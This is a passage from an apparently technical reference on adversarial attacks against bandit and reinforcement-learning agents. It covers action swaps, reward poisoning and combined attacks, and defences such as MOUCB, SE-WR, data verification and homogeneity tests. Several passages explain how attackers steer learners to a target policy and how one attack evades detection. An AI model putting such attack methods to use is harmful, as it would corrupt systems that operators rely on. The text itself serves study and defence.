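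Adding one bad action makes the target reachable through action swaps. Suppose the learner could also wait, which earns 0.05 and leaves it in the same state. The attacker could then replace the move with waiting, and the rival policy would be worth $0.05+0.25=0.3$. LCB-H's guarantee would then apply. Reward changes would still fail because they couldn't keep the learner out of the second state.

The negative result for swaps also depends on the ban on touching target actions. Without the ban, the exchange attack can make any policy look best, although it may need a swap in almost every step. In a plain bandit, occasional swaps of the target break the same kind of tie, with an attack cost estimated to grow only as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Rangi and colleagues list action manipulation with bounded rewards as infeasible, but their proof doesn't rule out a similar attack in reinforcement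 learning.

### Using both attacks together

The last row of the table is the combined attack that Rangi and colleagues propose. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker plays the target action instead and changes the reward to 0. To the learner, every non-target action seems to lead to the same next states as the target action but earn nothing, so the target looks best wherever its true mean reward is positive. The attacker doesn't have to know the rewards or how the states change and, unlike in LCB-H, doesn't have to search for the worst action.

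The cost of an attack depends on how often the learner chooses actions other than the target. Rangi and colleagues consider learners whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of episodes. The number of swaps and the sum of the reward changes then grow at the same rate. Both also rise with the inverse of the smallest mean reward of a target action, because a target with a small mean reward is only slightly better than an action that earns nothing.

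No attack can succeed against every learner of this kind if its total changes, $C$, grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Rangi and colleagues cite a robust algorithm whose regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt T + C^2$. Under such an attack, this regret is still sublinear, so the learner cannot settle on a bad target policy.

The combined attack's $\sqrt T$ cost and LCB-H's logarithmic cost against one particular learner rest on different assumptions about the learner's regret, so they don't show that the combined attack has a higher cost. The general bound for LCB-H also includes the learner's regret, so it would also grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ for the learners that Rangi and colleagues consider. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, their argument would give the combined attack a logarithmic cost.

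If rewards can take any value, the attacker no longer needs swaps. In the two-state example, any reward below −0.1 for the first move would make the rival policy worth less than 0.5. Rangi and colleagues' attacker lowers the reward further because they don't learn how actions lead from one state to another. They assume that a non-target action leads to the best possible later rewards and the target action to the worst, and subtract enough to offset the difference. Even with perfect estimates of the mean rewards, they would enter a reward slightly below −0.5. The total of the changes still grows only as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

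Several learners in the same environment are harder to steer than one, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can override every learner's action and reward. The learners look for an equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its own policy alone. The attacker must therefore make the target policy the only equilibrium in the game they observe. If another equilibrium, even an approximate one, avoided the target actions, the learners could settle on it and never follow the target policy.

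Liu and Lai show that in some of these games, neither swaps alone nor reward changes alone succeed at sublinear cost, even if the attacker knows the whole environment. This result covers attacks whose rule depends only on the current situation. They also describe conditions under which one method is enough.

An attacker who manipulates both actions and rewards can steer any learners with sublinear regret to a target policy at sublinear cost, and the learners rarely depart from that policy. The attacker needs to know the target policy, but not the environment or the learners' algorithms. If the attacker has only a goal, such as reducing one learner's reward, Liu and Lai propose an approximate version of the attack that must also find a suitable target policy. They analyse this version against V-learning, in which each learner updates its own policy separately.

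Their attack cost is the number of action swaps plus the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. Since rewards in these games lie between 0 and 1, a swap adds as much to the total as the largest possible reward change. An attacker trying to keep the total low would change rewards wherever that was enough and swap actions only where it had to control the next state.

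## Learners that withstand swapped actions

UCB fails under attack because it attributes every recorded reward to the arm it chose. A learner built to withstand swaps can either allow for them in its estimates or try to identify which arm the environment actually received. Liu and Lai's algorithm, MOUCB (maximum offset upper confidence bound), takes the first approach by adding to each arm's score the largest error that a given number of swaps could have caused.

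### How MOUCB allows for swaps

MOUCB needs a ceiling $A$ on the number of swaps in the whole run. Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest true mean. One swap changes the expected reward in its round by at most $D$, so $A$ swaps can move the apparent mean of an arm with $N_i$ choices by at most $AD/N_i$. Noise adds a further error of at most

$$\beta(N_i) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2K}{N_i}\log\frac{\pi^2N_i^2}{3\delta}}$$

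for all arms and rounds at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. However the attacker spends its swaps, the true mean $\mu_i$ is then at most

$$\hat\mu_i + \beta(N_i) + \frac{AD}{N_i}.$$

The learner doesn't know $D$, and the attacker can distort its estimate of that as well. This is why MOUCB starts by choosing every arm $2A$ times. Even if the attacker makes all $A$ swaps on the best and the worst arm, it can bring their apparent means closer together by at most $A\cdot D/(2A) = D/2$. At least half of the true difference remains visible, so $D$ is at most twice the largest difference the data allow:

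$$D \le 2\max_{j,k}\left\{\hat\mu_j-\hat\mu_k+\beta(N_j)+\beta(N_k)\right\}.$$

If the learner chose each arm only $A$ times, the attacker could make the best and worst arms look equally good, and the learner would have no such limit.

The whole algorithm is then short.

1. Choose each of the $K$ arms $2A$ times.
2. In every later round, give each arm the score
$$U_i = \hat\mu_i+\beta(N_i)+\frac{2A}{N_i}\max_{j,k}\left\{\hat\mu_j-\hat\mu_k+\beta(N_j)+\beta(N_k)\right\}.$$
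3. Choose the arm with the highest score and record the reward.

As in ordinary UCB, the best arm's score stays above its true mean, so the learner never permanently stops choosing it. The extra term shrinks as $1/N_i$, so a fixed number of false rewards has less effect on an arm as the learner records more rewards for it.

Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

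$$\sum_{i\ne\text{best}}\max\left\{\frac{8\sigma^2K}{\Delta_i}\log\frac{\pi^2T^2}{3\delta},\; A\left(\Delta_i+2D+8\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2K}{A}\log\frac{4\pi^2A^2}{3\delta}}\right)\right\}.$$

For a fixed number of arms this is of order $\max(\log T, A)$. If the ceiling grows only logarithmically, so does the regret.

The constants in the bound are too small. In the proof, the learner chooses an inferior arm only if two error terms add up to at least $\Delta_i$. Liu and Lai conclude that one of them must reach $\Delta_i$, but the larger may be only $\Delta_i/2$. Correcting this step multiplies the first expression by four and the second by two. The proof also leaves out the reward lost in the swapped rounds, which is at most $AD$. Neither correction affects the order of growth.

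### What the ceiling costs

Liu and Lai tested MOUCB in the ten-million-round simulation in which an attacker limited to 2,000 swaps had steered UCB away from the best arm. The ten arms have means from 0.1 to 1.0, and the attacker's target arm has a mean of 0.6. They set MOUCB's assumed limit on swaps to 3,000. Under both the oracle attack and the LCB attack, MOUCB chose the best arm almost as often as UCB does without an attacker.

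"Almost as often" still means a considerable loss of reward, because the plot's scale runs to ten million choices. The forced exploration takes $2\times3{,}000\times10 = 60{,}000$ rounds. Nine tenths of these go to inferior arms, which loses 27,000 units of reward. Afterwards the extra term makes the learner keep returning to those arms. If $\sigma$ was 0.1 and every reward equalled its mean, MOUCB would choose the arm with mean 0.9 about 60,000 times, compared with about 145 times for UCB.

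| Learner | Attack | Choices of inferior arms | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | none | about 220 | about 40 |
| MOUCB, $A=3{,}000$ | none | about 167,000 | about 52,000 |
| UCB | successful | nearly all | about 4 million |

These figures are this reference's own estimates. They fit Liu and Lai's regret plot for MOUCB, whose scale runs to 0.006, if that plot shows the loss per round. By these estimates, MOUCB's regret is over a thousand times UCB's normal regret, but only a little more than 1% of the loss a successful attack would cause. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. In the journal version, Liu and Lai describe $A$ as a setting that lets the operator balance performance against robustness.

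Forced exploration takes up a larger share of shorter runs. With the same ceiling, it would fill 60% of a run of 100,000 rounds, and with a thousand arms it would take six million rounds.

The simulated attacks were also a mild test, since Liu and Lai had designed them for UCB. If the attacker began swapping at once, it used up its 2,000 swaps within about 2,500 rounds, while MOUCB was still choosing all arms in turn. By the end of this forced exploration, each affected arm had roughly 250 false rewards among 6,000. The theorem also covers a attack that the simulation didn't test, in which an attacker who knows about MOUCB saves all 2,000 swaps for the best arm and lowers its apparent mean to 0.7, behind the arms at 0.8 and 0.9. The best arm's score would still be about 1.6, well above its true mean, so the learner would keep trying it until genuine rewards outweighed the false ones.

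### Swaps as corrupted rewards

Liu and Lai write that earlier robust algorithms "do not apply" to action manipulation, and cite one by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) that tolerates corrupted rewards. Liu and Lai give no reason for this claim, which is only partly right.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment draws a reward for every arm in every round. A swap then replaces the chosen arm's reward with another arm's, which changes the recorded reward by at most 1, so $C$ swaps amount to at most $C$ units of reward corruption. An algorithm that withstands any reward corruption totaling $C$ therefore also withstands $C$ swaps. The learner loses at most one further unit in each swapped round, because it actually receives the other arm's reward. This argument is an inference from the definitions, although Rangi and colleagues make a similar one for reinforcement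 learning. It doesn't cover normally distributed rewards, which have no upper limit.

The algorithm has to withstand changes that the adversary makes after seeing the learner's choice, and many robust algorithms don't. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversaries who see the choice before acting from those who must commit first. The methods that Lykouris's group and Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) propose for an unknown amount of corruption rely on choosing arms at random. If a learner tries an arm in one round out of a hundred, an adversary who must commit first has to corrupt that arm's reward in about a hundred rounds to spoil one observation, while one who sees the choice needs to act only once. An attacker who swaps arms always sees the choice, so Liu and Lai are right about these methods.

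Lykouris's group also has a simpler method for a known amount of corruption, and this one does carry over. Wang and colleagues call it SE-WR, for successive elimination with wide confidence radius. The learner keeps a list of candidate arms and chooses each of them once per cycle. After each cycle it drops every arm whose observed mean is more than

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{C}{N}\right)$$

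below the highest, where $N$ is the number of times it has chosen each candidate. The term $C/N$ does the same job as MOUCB's extra term. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can use 1 as the largest possible effect of a swap and doesn't have to estimate $D$ first.

Wang and colleagues prove that SE-WR has regret of order $\sum_i(\log T)/\Delta_i + KC$, even when the attacker sees the learner's choice. By the earlier noise-free calculation, SE-WR with a budget of 3,000 would lose about 66,000 units on Liu and Lai's ten arms, slightly more than MOUCB. However, SE-WR's margin allows for any rewards between 0 and 1, while MOUCB benefits from being set up for small noise.

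Wang and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $KC$, and an example extends this to swaps. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The attacker replaces the good arm with a bad one the first $C$ times the learner chooses it. Until then all arms look the same, so the learner has to try them one after another, more than $C$ times each. With ten arms and 3,000 swaps, it would spend about 13,500 rounds on bad arms on average before finding the good one. MOUCB's forced exploration spends 54,000 rounds on them, so at most about three quarters of those rounds are avoidable in this example.

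### Which guarantees cover an attacker who sees the choice

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic et al., 2020) uses a similar method for linear bandits, in which all arms share one vector of $d$ parameters. For linear contextual bandits, He et al. (2022) use a regression that weights each observation according to how confident the learner is about it.

Later papers disagree about whether these two methods face an attacker who sees the learner's action first. Wang and colleagues list them among the methods that do. Zeng and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on warm starts, include them in a group of robust methods and write that such work typically doesn't let the adversary see the action first. For the method from Bogunovic's group, the evidence favours Wang's reading. The group shows that a learner with the best possible regret without attacks can't keep its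 regret sublinear once the corruption reaches about $\sqrt T$. That limit can't hold for an adversary who commits first, because the algorithm of Gupta's group has sublinear regret against such an adversary for any sublinear amount of corruption.

The table lists the regret bounds by order of growth. $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other, and the $\sqrt T$ bounds for an unknown budget omit logarithmic factors.

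| Method | Adversary acts | Budget known | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris's group | before the choice | $(K\log T+KC)/\Delta$ | $CK^2(\log T)/\Delta$ |
| Gupta's group | before the choice | | $K(\log^2T)/\Delta+KC$ |
| Wang and colleagues | after the choice | $\sum_i(\log T)/\Delta_i+KC$ | $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$ |
| Bogunovic's group, linear bandits | after the choice | $\sqrt{dT\log(K/\delta)}+Cd^{3/2}\log T$ | $K\sqrt{KT}+K^2C^2$ for plain bandits |
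| MOUCB | after the choice, by swaps | $\max(\log T,A)$ for fixed $K$ | |

When the adversary commits before the learner chooses an arm, $C$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward, including arms the learner did not choose. The corruption levels in the first two rows are therefore on a different scale from those in the other rows.

### When nobody knows how many swaps to expect

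A news site can hardly know in advance how many swaps an attacker will make. If it sets the upper bound too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and Wang and colleagues warn that a learner like SE-WR may then have linear regret.

The PE-WR algorithm does not need to know an upper bound on the number of false rewards. It divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the last, and estimates the arms' rewards afresh in each phase. In the early phases it assumes a large number of false rewards and drops arms cautiously. It then halves the assumed number with each phase. Once that number falls below the true one, the learner may drop the best arm by mistake, but it is still cautious enough to guarantee that it keeps an arm nearly as good. These mistakes account for the $KC^2$ term in the regret bound.

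Another of their algorithms runs about $\log_2T$ copies of a learner designed for a known attack budget, each assuming a different budget, and learns which copy to follow. Its regret, again up to logarithmic factors, is of order $KC\sqrt T$ or $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$, depending on how it selects the copy.

These guarantees are weak for runs as long as those Liu and Lai simulated. With ten arms and ten million rounds, $KC^2$ exceeds the number of rounds once $C$ passes 1,000. Steering plain UCB to the second-worst arm takes about 1,250 to 1,300 swaps. At 1,300 swaps, the bound with $T^{2/3}$ still rules out some losses, but it allows a loss of more than five million units.

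Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues adapt a result from Zuo and from He's group: if a learner has regret $R(T)$ without an attack, an attacker with a budget of order $R(T)$ can make its regret linear. The oracle attack gives the same result for swaps unless the target is the worst arm, because the number of swaps it needs is proportional to the learner's regret. A logarithmic number of swaps is therefore enough to defeat a learner whose regret is logarithmic without an attack. To withstand about $\sqrt T$ swaps, a learner must accept a regret of about $\sqrt T$ even if nobody attacks. MOUCB makes this trade-off explicit, since its operator chooses $A$ and that choice adds regret in every run.

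### Robust reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a robust learner must also tolerate errors in what it learns about how actions change the state. BARBAR-RL, an algorithm by Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), allows for corrupted state changes as well as corrupted rewards. Rangi and colleagues use its regret bound of order $\sqrt T+C^2$ to derive their lower bound on the attack cost. They argue that the regret bound covers action manipulation by an attacker who sees the learner's actions, because swapping an action is one way of changing the reward and the next state.

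If that is right, BARBAR-RL withstands LCB-H whenever the number of swaps stays logarithmic, since $\log^2T$ is small compared with $\sqrt T$. But against a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$, the general bound on the number of swaps LCB-H makes is at least of order $\sqrt T$. With that many swaps, $C^2$ is of order $T$ and BARBAR-RL's guarantee is vacuous. The order of growth also leaves out the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, and these factors made LCB-H's own bounds useless at the scale of its simulation.

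In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), Liu, Lai and colleagues study a related problem in which an adversary replaces each action with a fixed probability, and the learner looks for the policy that does best under these conditions. For example, a robot that expects an occasional wrong step would walk further from the edge of a cliff. Such a policy limits the direct damage from swaps that never stop. LCB-H and the attacks on bandits, however, need few swaps and do most of their damage afterwards, through the learner's false records.

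### Confirming which arm was played

All these learners accept false records and try to limit their effect. An operator could instead obtain a small amount of reliable information. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach to reward poisoning. Its learner can check some rewards against a trustworthy source, and on the order of $\log T$ checks are enough to restore logarithmic regret.

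Such checks can miss a swap, depending on what the operator compares. If the news site checks its click record against the visitor's browser, the two match because the visitor didn't click, but the site's record has the wrong article name. A check that fetches a new, trustworthy reward from the chosen arm would avoid the problem, but only if the attacker can't swap that choice too.

A learner can counter the attack directly by confirming which arm was played. The browser could report which article it displayed, and a drone could report which manoeuvre it carried out. If the learner assigns each reward to the confirmed arm, its records are as accurate as the attacker's. Each swap then loses the site only the difference between the two articles' click rates for one visitor. With the three articles used earlier, 1,000 swaps would lose it at most 400 clicks on average, compared with nearly 200,000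 over a million visitors under a successful attack.

The confirmation must reach the learner by a route that the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who can change the choice on its way to the browser may also be able to change the confirmation on its way back. A digital signature from the device would prevent this, unless the attacker has taken over the device.

Occasional confirmation may be enough to expose an attack. If the operator checks a random 1% of rounds and the attacker can't tell which, the chance that all 1,160 swaps of the oracle attack go undetected is $0.99^{1160}$, or less than one in 100,000. With checks in 0.1% of rounds, the chance rises to 31%. The operator could also follow the approach of Rangi and Tran-Thanh's group and confirm every choice until one arm is clearly best, then keep to that arm and stop learning. Later swaps couldn't mislead such a learner, but it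 also couldn't adapt to change. These uses of confirmation are inferred from how the attack works, and none of the work cited here has tested them.

### Looking for rewards that don't belong together

A learner that can't verify its data may still detect that an arm's rewards have changed. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a homogeneity test, which checks whether all the rewards recorded under an arm could come from one distribution.

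After each round, the learner puts an interval around the arm's observed mean, with a width based on the same error margin that the LCB attacker uses for its own records. Without an attack, every interval in the run contains its arm's true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner raises an alarm if the intervals for some arm have no point in common, so the chance of a false alarm at any time in the run is at most $\delta$. The paper only suggests options for what the learner should do after an alarm, such as restarting the estimates.

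In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the reward-poisoning attack by Jun and colleagues against UCB with high probability. Zhiwei Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that evades it. The first time the learner chooses an arm, the attacker lowers the reward by some amount, and it subtracts the same amount every time after that, so the arm's false rewards are consistent with one another. The exception is the arm that the learner chooses in the first round. If its first reward exceeds the target's mean by more than the margin for a single reward, an attack on UCB that stays undetected will almost certainly fail.

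The paper mentions swaps only as related work, and its experiments cover only reward poisoning. Based on the test's rule, its performance against swaps would depend on when they begin.

The test would miss the oracle attack if the attack started in the first round. Every reward recorded under a non-target arm would then come from the worst arm, so each of those arms would have a homogeneous record. The test can show that the rewards recorded under an arm come from one distribution, but not that the arm generated them. An attacker that changes rewards has to plan to keep the record homogeneous, while the oracle attack does so without planning.

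The LCB attack doesn't tamper with the opening rewards, which could make it detectable. With ten arms, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin for a single reward is 0.36. If the best arm's first reward is 1.0 and the next ones come from the worst arm, with a mean of 0.1, the intervals separate after about three swaps. The attack would be much harder to notice on a site that records clicks, where $\sigma$ is 1/2. With three articles, the margin for a single reward is about 1.6, wider than the whole range from 0 to 1, so one genuine opening click can't raise an alarm.

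The test is more useful against an attacker who arrives late. Suppose the news site has shown article A to 10,000 visitors and recorded a click rate of 0.60 before the attacker starts swapping in article C. If clicks arrive at their average rates, the alarm goes off after about 2,000 swaps, when A's observed rate has fallen to 0.53. The attacker would need about 10,000 swaps to lower A's observed rate to article B's 0.40. A popular story that goes out of date would set off the same alarm, so the operator of a real news site would still have to find out whether anyone had attacked.
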